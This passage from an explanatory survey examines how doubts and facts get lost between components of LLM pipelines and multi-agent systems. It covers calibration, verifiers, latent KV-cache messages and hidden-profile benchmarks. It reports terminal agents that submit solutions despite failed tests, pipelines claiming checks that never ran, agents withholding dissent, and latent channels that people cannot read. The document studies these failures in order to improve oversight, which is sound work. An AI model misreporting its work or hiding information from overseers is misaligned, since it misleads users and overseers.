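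Shi and colleagues argue that detailed written descriptions require too much computation, because each later step has to process a growing history. LProp used the fewest tokens of any method in their main comparison. With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, it used about 578 per question, against 4,489 for UProp and 4,733 for AUQ, a method that stores written explanations and has the model reflect on them. But these other methods either sample repeatedly or generate long reflections, and the comparison didn't include the 128-token summary, which may be the practical option that needs the least computation for many pipelines.

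LProp also needs access to a model's hidden states, which developers generally don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet. Its trained parts fit one model and may need refitting for another. A written summary has neither restriction. (Passing internal states between models in place of text, known as latent communication, has other uses besides conveying doubt.)

No carrier can preserve an alternative that the source never considered. On HotpotQA, LProp builds its list from four sampled answers and a catch-all category for everything else, so it can't recover a correct answer that is missing from those four. In the original hoist run, the answering model never received the notice, so even a complete record of its doubts would probably not have included 400 kg.

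### What hedging words carry

A model's ordinary text already contains some expressions of doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". A later component could treat these words as a signal if the model used them consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They didn't require "probably" to mean the same to a model as it does to a person. It was enough for each model to use the word at a similar level of confidence from one task to the next. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled *K* further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it:

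confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ *K*).

For example, if 3 of 20 answers contradict a sentence, its confidence is 0.85. The value of a hedging word is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. Liu and Cohan also calculated a value for sentences with no hedge.

Within one dataset, these values were fairly stable. They predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A component that had learned what "likely" meant in answers about one subject could therefore misread it in answers about another.

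Different words also had similar values. The standard deviation of the values within a dataset was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Most models still ranked the words in a similar order across datasets, largely because unhedged sentences had a distinct place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with no drop.

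So the wording of a hedge adds little information beyond the fact that the model hedged. Liu and Cohan tried prompting four of the models by telling them that they had good access to their own uncertainty, but the values of the different words moved even closer together.

These results apply to short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. A fuller explanation can express doubt in more detail, as the written descriptions in the confidence-laundering experiment did. Agreement between repeated answers is only an estimate of what a model "believes", and researchers also have ways to read this from its internal states.

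### Reliable scores for each step can mislead about the whole

Confidence scores are *calibrated* when, for example, claims given 70% are right 70% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if every component in a pipeline reports calibrated scores, the harness can't necessarily combine them into a calibrated score for the answer.

Suppose that an agent takes ten steps and each is right in 90% of runs, with a reported confidence of 0.9. Every step is then calibrated. The share of runs in which all ten steps are right still depends on how the errors coincide:

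- If errors are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
- If all the errors fall in the same runs, it is 90%.
- If each step fails in a different tenth of the runs, it is zero.

Multiplying the scores gives the right result only if errors at different steps are independent. That is a poor assumption for agents, because each step builds on the output of earlier ones. Lin and colleagues measured runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were linked.

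In those runs, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the scores from all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. A developer who checks only average calibration could therefore miss overconfidence just before the agent answers.

### What a threshold removes

A verifier's score often stays in the harness. In a compliance assistant that Xia and colleagues describe, the verifier's output determines whether an answer goes to a human reviewer or straight to the user. With a threshold of 0.5, drafts that score 0.55 and 0.95 both go to the user.

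Suppose the scores are calibrated, and the verifier gives 0.55 to 100 answers and 0.95 to another 100. About 45 answers in the first group are wrong, and about 5 in the second. Users receive 200 answers that look equally reliable, but about 50 are wrong. If the harness attached a warning to the answers that scored 0.55, it would mark about 45 of those 50. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would block the same 45 errors, along with about 55 correct answers.

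It therefore makes sense to pass the score on with the decision, provided that later components can interpret it. Xia and colleagues point out that different uses need different properties. To pick out the most doubtful answers for review, the scores only have to be in roughly the right order. To apply a fixed threshold, a score of 0.5 has to mean the same thing for every kind of question.

What the score measures also matters. The AWS verifier scores only agreement with the reference passages, so if all five passages give the old limit, "500 kg" could reasonably score 0.95. Passing that score to the technician would make the wrong answer look safer.

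When the harness discards a doubt, people later in the pipeline can't easily restore it. Xia and colleagues note that human oversight can't recover a signal lost between components. For example, a reviewer who sees only accepted answers has no reason to pick out the one that barely passed.

### Errors that agents miss, and errors they find but don't fix

Some agents verify their own work. A terminal agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, can test its work by running it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliable these tests are.

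In one example, an agent had to write a script that waits for a database to start. The agent tested the script on an address that included a port number. The test failed because the script had treated the host and port as the name of the database. The agent fixed the script and tested it again.

Luo and colleagues ran ten agents on the benchmark TerminalBench2.1, three times each. For each run, language-model judges identified the first point when the agent had a complete solution, and recorded whether its later checks found an error, found no error or gave no usable result. Luo and colleagues then rebuilt that first solution by replaying the agent's commands in a fresh environment, and graded it with the benchmark's official test. This let them compare the results of the agent's checks with whether the solution was correct.

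| Measure | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Of complete first solutions, the share that the agent checks | 99.53% |
| Verification outcome rate | Of those checks, the share with a usable result | 99.36% |
| Error detection rate | Of wrong solutions, the share in which the check finds an error | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | Of solutions in which the check finds an error, the share that are wrong | 92.65% |
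| Correct pass rate | Of correct solutions, the share that pass | 90.25% |
| Verification pass reliability | Of solutions that pass, the share that are correct | 51.52% |
| Repair success rate | Of wrong solutions with a detected error, the share that end up correct | 49.36% |

The agents almost always checked their work. When a check reported an error, there usually was one. But only about half of the solutions that passed were correct, even though correct solutions passed 90% of the time.

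A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that 30 of 100 first solutions are correct and 70 are wrong. About 27 of the correct ones pass. The checks detect errors in 43 of the wrong ones and miss the other 27, nearly all of which pass too. There are then 54 passes, and half of them are wrong. The agents repair 21 of the 43 detected errors. At the end, 49 solutions are still wrong: 27 with errors that the checks missed, and 22 with errors that they found. (These are averages over ten agents, so the sketch doesn't describe any one of them.)

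Those 22 are a clear case of held information, because the log contains a failed test of the work the agent submitted. The repair rate does not show whether the agent kept trying and failed, or whether its final message mentioned the fault. An agent that reported "one test still fails" would have told the user about its doubt, but would get the same score as one that reported success.

Checking was still worthwhile, as accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the final one. Agents that repaired more of their detected errors also did better overall, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. This doesn't prove that better repair would produce the same improvement by itself, because successful repairs count directly toward final accuracy and stronger models are probably better at both repairing errors and solving tasks overall. All ten models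 ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, which may have affected how often they checked.

Training can improve a model's ability to check and repair solutions. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger one, GLM-5.2, take over to check and repair it. They then trained the smaller model on the stronger one's part of each successful run. This raised the share of tasks that three Qwen3.5 models solved at the first attempt by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Training on runs that the stronger model had completed alone raised it by 4.5 to 8.6 points. One likely reason for the difference is that a model needs practice with the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

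### Reports of checks that never ran

A pipeline's answer can also include a claim that something was checked when it was not. A language model can write "confirmed against the manufacturer's latest notices" whether or not the run included that search, and the technician can't tell which from the sentence. A false claim is worse than no mention of the notices because it gives the technician a reason not to look further.

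The harness can guard against this by compiling the record of checks itself, from the commands that ran and their results. If the log contains no search for notices, the harness can remove the claim or mark it as unsupported. A record of commands establishes that a check took place, but not that it was adequate, as the passes in the terminal study show.

### Five checks and a shared blind spot

A verifier can pass on much more than a score or a verdict. In one design for writing mathematical proofs, the verifier lists each error or gap it finds in a bug report. The harness returns this report to the solver, so the solver can act on the verifier's doubts when it revises the proof and submits it again. The harness accepts a proof only after it has passed five checks, so a single lucky pass is not enough.

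Repeating the check works well against errors that the verifier misses by chance. If it misses such an error 40% of the time, independently on each check, a wrong proof passes all five checks only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Requiring five passes in a row also delays good proofs. A correct proof that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time, and the solver may receive reports of bugs that do not exist.

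Some errors are not a matter of chance. The solver and the verifier may be the same model, or may have learned the same false rule from similar training data. If the solver relies on that rule in a proof, the verifier will accept the step every time. Let *b* be the share of wrong proofs whose only errors fall in this shared blind spot, and *m* the chance of missing any other wrong proof on one check. After *n* checks, the share of wrong proofs that still pass is

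*b* + (1 − *b*) × *mⁿ*.

With *b* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.4, this is 46% after one check and about 11% after five. More checks can bring it close to 10% but never below. Returning bug reports to the solver doesn't help with errors that neither component detects, because the verifier doesn't report them. It may increase their share of the remaining errors, since the solver revises a proof until the verifier stops finding faults, and a revision can replace a detectable error with an undetected one.

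Using a different model as the verifier can shrink the blind spot if the two models make different mistakes. In the hoist pipeline, though, the blind spot comes from both how the components were trained and what they read. The answering model and the verifier read the same five documents, which all give 500 kg. A different verifier, or even five of them, would probably accept the answer after reading those documents. To find the error, the verifier would have to run its own search for later notices or read further down the reranker's list.

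## How much is lost when components communicate in text?

Components can pass written summaries to one another instead of scores, but a summary can lose information too. Suppose a developer adds a model to the hoist pipeline that reads all 20 retrieved documents and writes a short summary for the answering model. If the summary reads "the documents give a limit of 500 kg", the correction notice is missing again.

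### The data processing inequality

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context that a component has read, and *M* a message that it writes from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, is

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

As in UProp, *I* is mutual information, here how much reading the context (or the message) reduces uncertainty about the answer on average. Rewriting the context can therefore lose information about the answer but can't add any.

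A question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits of uncertainty. If the context determines the right answer, *I*(*Y*; *C*) is 2 bits. If the message rules out two of the answers and leaves the other two equally likely, *I*(*Y*; *M*) is 1 bit. A reader with the context can always be right, but a reader with only the message can be right at most half the time.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) derives the matching result for error rates. A reader with the full context could write the same message and decide from that alone, so the lowest possible error rate with the full context is never higher than with only the message.

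A message can satisfy the inequality without losing anything. "The answer is B" keeps both bits in the four-answer example, and "the limit is now 400 kg" would keep everything needed to answer the hoist question. The inequality applies only when the message comes from *C* alone, so a component that runs a new search can add information that *C* lacked.

### One model against several

Tran and Kiela reasoned that one model working in a single context should do at least as well as several models that exchange messages. Systems with several models often generate more text in total, which can by itself improve their results. Tran and Kiela therefore gave every system the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates reasoning before it answers.

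Tran and Kiela's main comparison was with a sequential system, in which a planner divides the question into steps, workers each take one step and pass a message forward, and a final model combines the results. The workers share the token budget equally. They also tested four other designs, including a debate in which two models answer separately and then criticise each other. The table shows average accuracy (%) for four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts.

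| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Sequential system | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single model did worst with 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets it stayed about 4 points ahead of the sequential system, but its lead over debate shrank to 0.6 points.

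Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single model but not as a sequential system. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened with the single model on 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequential system got right.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found a similar pattern. Systems of communicating models scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models that could answer several times or had a matched budget. In 123 comparisons, the communicating system beat a single model that answered once, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer repeatedly.

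One of the audited studies shows why the choice of baseline matters. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a majority vote over five attempts was right 74.7% of the time. A debate that started from those same five answers reached 71.5%. It looked better than a single attempt, but the discussion had made the result about 3 points worse than a simple vote. (When each component holds different facts, a vote can't replace communication, and group decisions of that kind raise problems of their own.)

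### Readers that miss part of the context

The main objection to applying the inequality here is that it compares ideal readers, whereas a real model may overlook much of a long context. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing *C* with a degraded version, *C*̃, that contains only what the model uses. *C*̃ may be less informative than *M*, even though *C* is not, so a good summary can help a real model more than the full text would.

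They tested this by damaging the context given to one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model stayed ahead of the sequential system, but at 70% the sequential system was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but deleting them did not. The single model also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Of these four kinds of damage, the added sentences most resemble an ordinary RAG prompt, so the experiment gives little reason to divide such a prompt among several models.

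### Small models that summarise for larger ones

Stronger support for the objection comes from pipelines in which a small model, the compressor, condenses long documents for a larger one, the predictor. (Compaction similarly condenses an agent's own conversation.) In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested these pipelines on questions about patient records and company filings. The compressor read the question and the documents, and the predictor answered from the compressor's summary.

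On the patient records, the best pipelines with compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 4 points higher than GPT-4o did with the uncompressed text. On the company filings, they reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy. The summaries could not have contained more information about the answers than the records did, so they must have made the information easier to use.

The compressor's size mattered more than the predictor's. On the patient records, increasing the Qwen-2.5 compressor from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%. Increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%. We would expect this from the inequality, because a better predictor can't recover a fact that the summary omits, except from memory. Larger compressors also wrote summaries with up to 4.6 times fewer tokens.

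When the compressor was at fault, its summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of cases and no answer in 33.3%. In the other 30.4%, it left out details that the answer required. A predictor that sees only the summary has little chance of catching a wrong answer that the compressor introduced.

He and colleagues also estimated how much information each summary *Z* carried about its document *X*. For *N* documents, their estimate is the average of

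log *p*(*Z* | *X*) − log [(1/*N*) Σ *p*(*Z* | *X*′)], summed over all *N* documents *X*′.

The estimate measures how much more probable the summary is given its own document than given a typical document in the set. It rose with compressor size and was closely related to how well a model could predict text from the summaries. But it can't exceed log *N*, which is 4 bits for 16 documents, and a summary reaches that maximum once it clearly matches only one of them. A summary of the hoist notice could reach it by giving the notice's serial number, even if it left out the new limit. A high value doesn't guarantee that the summary contains the fact needed to answer a particular question.

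### What a message has to contain

A message can fail because its format can't hold the necessary information, because the sender picks the wrong facts, or because the reader misuses what it receives. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses artificial tasks to separate these three causes.

In one example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that they match. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help, because they are 50% whether or not the connectors match. The agents need to exchange the connector names. In a fuller version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and forwarding the product details gave 60. The two Qwen models in this test had reported their probabilities exactly,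 so the 16 errors came from sharing only probabilities. This is an extreme case of the loss that occurs when a component passes on only a score.

Another task tested whether the sender could choose the right facts. One agent had a table of yes-or-no service decisions for 16 or 64 error codes, and a second agent knew which code the customer had. If the first agent doesn't know the code, it has to send the whole table. With messages limited to 64 tokens, 74 out of 100 answers were correct when the first agent sent as many entries as would fit. When the second agent sent the code first, all 100 were correct.

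Asking first was unnecessary when the message used a more compact format. Chu and Shen rewrote the table in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four yes-or-no entries. The full table then fit within the same 64 tokens, and all 50 sampled answers were correct.

A complete message can still be hard to use. Chu and Shen enlarged the table to 1,024 entries, which fit within 256 tokens in hexadecimal. Qwen3.5-27B received every entry but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen raised the limit to 32,768, so the three errors came from decoding the message. When the agents exchanged a question and a reply instead, the model answered all 25 correctly with messages limited to 64 tokens and reasoning to 4,096.

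In the hoist pipeline, the answering model could similarly query the summarising model for any document that gives a different limit, but it would have to generate that query itself. In Chu and Shen's tests, a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. With that model, the two-step method produced 35 correct answers, compared with 37 for sending part of the table.

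### Does a token carry too little?

A common argument against text is that each token carries far less information than a model's internal state. Liu (2026) compares the two in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text. A token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can carry at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 15 to 17 bits for typical vocabularies. A *hidden state*, the list of numbers a model computes for a token at one of its layers, often has 4,096 or more entries, and Liu puts its raw capacity at over 40,000 bits.

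The comparison is between one token and one state, but a message has many tokens. At 15 bits each, 3,000 tokens could carry up to 45,000 bits. Liu acknowledges that longer messages can encode more, and attributes the practical problem to limited message length and to what the sender includes.

Raw capacity is also a poor measure of usefulness. The four-answer question needs only 2 bits, however large the state that contains them. The sender computes its hidden states from the context, so the data processing inequality also applies to them, and they can't hold more information about the answer than the context does.

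Text can also reproduce a source exactly. If the summarising model copies the sentence that lowers the limit to 400 kg, the answering model gets every word of it. Text more often loses information that was never in the source, such as the sending model's uncertainty.

### How one model passes its internal state to another

Many methods of latent communication, or passing internal states instead of text, use the *key-value cache* (KV cache), which a model builds whenever it reads. The process has four steps:

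1. The sender reads its text and computes a hidden state for every token at every layer.
2. From these states, it computes a key and a value for each token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.
3. The harness copies some or all of the cache to the receiver.
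4. The receiver adds the copied cache to its own and generates text as though it had read the sender's material.

Some methods pass hidden states instead. These contain less than the full cache because they leave out the keys a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens.

Direct copying works between instances of the same model. Different models represent information differently, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained an adapter to convert one model's cache for another. The adapter first removes the sender's position codes from the keys. It matches layers by relative depth, so layer 10 of a 40-layer receiver gets data from layer 9 of a 36-layer sender. Small neural networks then convert the keys and values, and the adapter adds the receiver's own position codes. Chen and colleagues first trained the adapter to reproduce the cache the receiver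 would have built from the same text, and then to help the receiver generate correct answers.

Researchers measured how much of a cache the receiver needs, using two copies of Qwen3-4B. They divided the cache into 288 groups and blanked out most of them. When the receiver could also read the question, it solved 88.3% of school mathematics problems with only 10 groups, compared with 91.7% with all 288. Without the question, accuracy remained low even with 150 groups. So most of the cache was redundant for a receiver that already had the question.

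### Results against text

Three experiments compared latent messages with text on questions whose evidence was divided among several models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each experiment's own scoring rule.

| Method and models | Text messages | One model with all the text | Latent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Cache Flow, two copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 20.5 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
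| Chen and colleagues' adapter, two Qwen3-8B senders and a Qwen3-4B receiver | 23.8 | 35.9 | 56.0 |
| CacheBack, four copies of Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | Not reported | 55.3 |

In the first experiment, from *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), each model read five paragraphs, one of which contained half the evidence. Latent messages led to more accurate answers than text, and a complete answer took an average of 94 milliseconds instead of 502. But text messages also led to more accurate answers than giving a single model all ten paragraphs. The small model was evidently poor at using a longer prompt, so scoring higher than full text doesn't mean that a message carried more information.

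In the second experiment, the text messages contained the senders' complete documents, so they omitted nothing. The single model had the same documents in one prompt, yet its score differed from that of the text messages by 12 points, so the layout of the prompt must have had a large effect. The latent messages can't have held more about the answers than the documents did. Training probably explains much of their higher score, because Chen and colleagues had trained the adapter on this task. Latent Cache Flow's adapter had also been trained on questions from the same collection as its test questions.

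The advantage was less consistent on unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues also tested six pairings of Qwen3 models in which both models saw the question. Latent messages beat text for every pairing on all three benchmarks related to the adapter's training. But text did better for every pairing on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, and for five of the six pairings on a medical test.

When only the sender saw the question, systems using text messages scored 18.6% to 56.8% on school mathematics problems, while those using latent messages scored 81.6% to 91.4%. The text scores reflect how badly the senders passed on the problem, which they could have copied word for word.

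*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) presents CacheBack, a method that needs no training. Three models read different Wikipedia pages, and a fourth answers a question using their messages. The harness gives each sender the question, measures which parts of the sender's material the question draws attention to, and sends only those parts. In the setting shown in the table, it sent a quarter of the material. The median time to finish an answer fell from 612 seconds to 192, mainly because the senders no longer wrote reports one token at a time.

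This selection depended on the question. When Rossi and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated one and sent a sixteenth of the material, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. The benchmark had only 50 tasks, and the table shows the most accurate of several compression settings, so 14.7 points probably overstates the gain.

Part of CacheBack's advantage over written reports may also come from quoting the sources instead of summarising them, rather than from latent communication. Most of the selected parts correspond to words in the source pages, and Rossi and colleagues note that the harness could send those words as ordinary tokens. That would make the messages 75 times smaller. A comparison with exact quotations of the same passages would help settle how much latent communication contributes.

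### A channel people can't read

When components communicate in text, an investigator can search the log of a hoist run for "400" and find where the figure disappeared. A KV cache is a large block of numbers, so searching it for "400" would find nothing useful. The counterfactual test still works in principle, since a developer can replace one cache with another and rerun the later stages, but it would be much harder to tell which missing fact to restore.

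Liu suggests using latent messages between closely linked components and text wherever people need to oversee the system. This saves time, but it would make handoffs between components unreadable, and facts often disappear at those handoffs. A harness could prompt the sender for a text version of each latent message, and CacheBack builds on a system with a debugging mode that does something similar. But the text version is a separate output, so it can omit something that influenced the receiver.

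Sharing caches also has practical drawbacks. As with LProp, developers need access to the models' internals, and Chen and colleagues' method needs a new adapter for each pair of models. A full cache takes far more space than text. Qwen3-8B's cache takes 144 KiB per token, so a 10,000-token document would need about 1.4 GiB.

Research on the internal representations that models can put into words may eventually make this channel easier to inspect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens looks for concepts that the model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize". It measures how that activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts.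 In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the work, Dehaene and Naccache place these representations in a band of the model's middle layers.

If only some of a model's internal representations are reportable, text can lose information in two ways. The model may leave out something it could have written, or it may hold the information in a form it can't readily express. Better instructions or a longer message could help with the first problem but probably not the second. The hoist notice is an example of the first, because a model that has read it can quote it. A latent message might carry both kinds of information, but a tool that finds only reportable concepts would miss the second kind.

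## Can several agents combine what each one holds?

Some questions can be answered correctly only by combining facts that different components hold. Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced a task now called the *hidden profile*.

Suppose three agents have to choose between options A and B. All three know the same three merits of B, and each also knows two merits of A that the others don't. Each agent counts three merits against two and prefers B, so a vote before any discussion would unanimously choose B. But together they know six merits of A, so the pooled facts favour A by six to three. Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for what follows only from pooled facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) notes that groups need to exchange information in such cases, because voting or averaging preferences is not enough.

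The agents don't have to exchange everything. If the first agent mentions both of the merits of A that it holds, each of the others counts four merits against three and switches to A, which gives A a majority. If it mentions only one, the others see a tie.

Private facts are less likely than shared ones to be mentioned by chance. Suppose each agent mentions one of its five facts at random. Three agents hold each merit of B, so the probability that at least one of them mentions a given merit is 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%. Only one agent holds each merit of A, so the probability for a given merit is 20%.

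Human groups show the same imbalance. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed substantially more shared than unique information. Groups whose facts were split among their members were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Financial incentives don't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave group members the same preferences and a financial incentive, and the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

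### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profile tasks. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill. All four know seven facts, including that West City's hotels are ready and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

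Each agent also knows one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

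Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from published studies of human groups, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They ran each generated task ten times with all the facts given to every agent and ten times with the facts divided, and recorded the agents' choices before any discussion. They kept 57 of the 200, those on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts.

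The benchmark's main control gives one model all the facts. If the model can solve a task this way but a group of copies fails it, the difficulty of the reasoning doesn't explain the group's failure.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When the facts were divided among agents, accuracy ranged from 8.2% to 21.7% without discussion and averaged 30.1% after discussion. Single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

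Bigger or stronger models did not reliably pool information better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 21.7% to 67.1%, against 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its score with all the facts, and discussion did not help GPT-5 Nano. The gap hasn't closed since these models came out in 2025. In tests by Babu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% after its agents took turns speaking and 95.4% with all the facts.

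After discussion, people did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks. Groups of four people improved from 12.5% to 38.5% after a 15-minute chat. People with all the facts scored 60.4%, so discussion closed about 54% of the gap. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3% and scored 73.3% with all the facts, so discussion closed about 31% of its gap.

### Did the agents fail to share or fail to reason?

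The full-information control doesn't quite settle this, because reading every fact in one prompt may be easier than picking the facts out of a conversation. Li and colleagues therefore forced each agent to post everything it knew in the first round. In another condition, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 18 of the tasks. The last row is for a structured discussion, one of the remedies described below.

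| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Every agent posts all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |
| Structured discussion | 80.0 | 72.7 |

Once the facts were in the conversation, both models nearly always used them correctly. This is strong evidence that the agents had failed to share. (Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark after ordinary discussion, so either these 18 tasks were unusually hard for it or something else about the set-up differed.)

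The set-up made sharing difficult, though. The prompt asked for replies of one or two sentences and listed each agent's facts in random order. In the evacuation task, an agent choosing one of its eight facts at random would choose the private one an eighth of the time. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they held different information raised accuracy on the three handwritten tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The length limit may have made that last instruction harder to follow.

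### Early agreement and withheld dissent

Li and colleagues also blame early agreement, and quote agents that settle on East Town before the private facts have been shared. Their numerical evidence is weak. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 23.3% with 15 rounds of discussion to 13.3% with 20, but the error margins are wide enough that the drop may be due to chance.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured conformity more directly. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority repeats the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. If it states its own answer, agents that see the disagreement may reconsider, and *γ* is the net rate at which reconsidering moves them toward the right answer. When nearly every agent is wrong,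 the number of correct agents is multiplied in each round by

Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The correct minority grows when Λ is above 1, which happens when *c* is below

*c*\* = *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*).

With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the critical rate of withheld dissent is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% per round when agents withhold dissent 40% of the time and shrinks by 17% per round when they withhold it 70% of the time.

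Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by asking each agent for its answer twice in every round, once publicly and once in a query hidden from the other agents. The private reply is still generated text, and the researchers don't claim that it reveals what a model believes. On their own hidden profile task, on HiddenBench and on a medical benchmark, the gain from discussion fell as withholding rose relative to the critical value. The relationship was unclear on MuSiQue.

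They also set *c* directly in four models. When every agent had to follow the majority, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When no agent could follow it, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Withheld dissent therefore can't be the main problem for those three.

Models that reason before answering had a different weakness. They withheld dissent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to post only evidence that supported their own choice. Mansuri and colleagues estimate a team's accuracy as roughly

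accuracy ≈ share of rounds with enough evidence posted × share of those answered correctly.

GPT-4o-mini posted enough evidence more often than the reasoning models did, but used it less well. Although it was the weaker model, it gained more from discussion. Switching reasoning off also increased the gain from discussion.

### When the group hears an expert and compromises

A fact that only one agent holds can reach the group and still have little effect. Sometimes this is reasonable. In the three-agent example, one merit of A only produces a tie. It is harder to justify when the other agents know that the speaker is better informed.

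In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four small models rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. In one discussion, this expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the moon's light side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent praised the points on both sides and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

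Teams that compromised more made larger errors relative to the expert. The correlation was 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on a hidden profile task about electing a student president, but this doesn't prove that compromise caused the errors. Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not test models without that training.

They conclude that teams have more trouble using expertise than finding it. The moon task supports this: the team's error exceeded the expert's by 78.7% when nobody identified the expert and by 81.8% when the team knew who it was. Their hidden profile task fits the conclusion less well. When each agent held the private facts about one candidate, telling the team who knew what reduced the excess error from 66.0% to 17.3%. That difference is about two standard errors, so it is uncertain, but it suggests that knowing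 who holds which facts can help when the facts are spread across several agents.

Pappu and colleagues also report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their experts on standard benchmarks. The "experts" here are a hypothetical team that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one, so lucky guesses count as expertise. Teams were often only slightly worse than the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the 41.1% shortfall occurred, the team scored 28% and the best model 29%.

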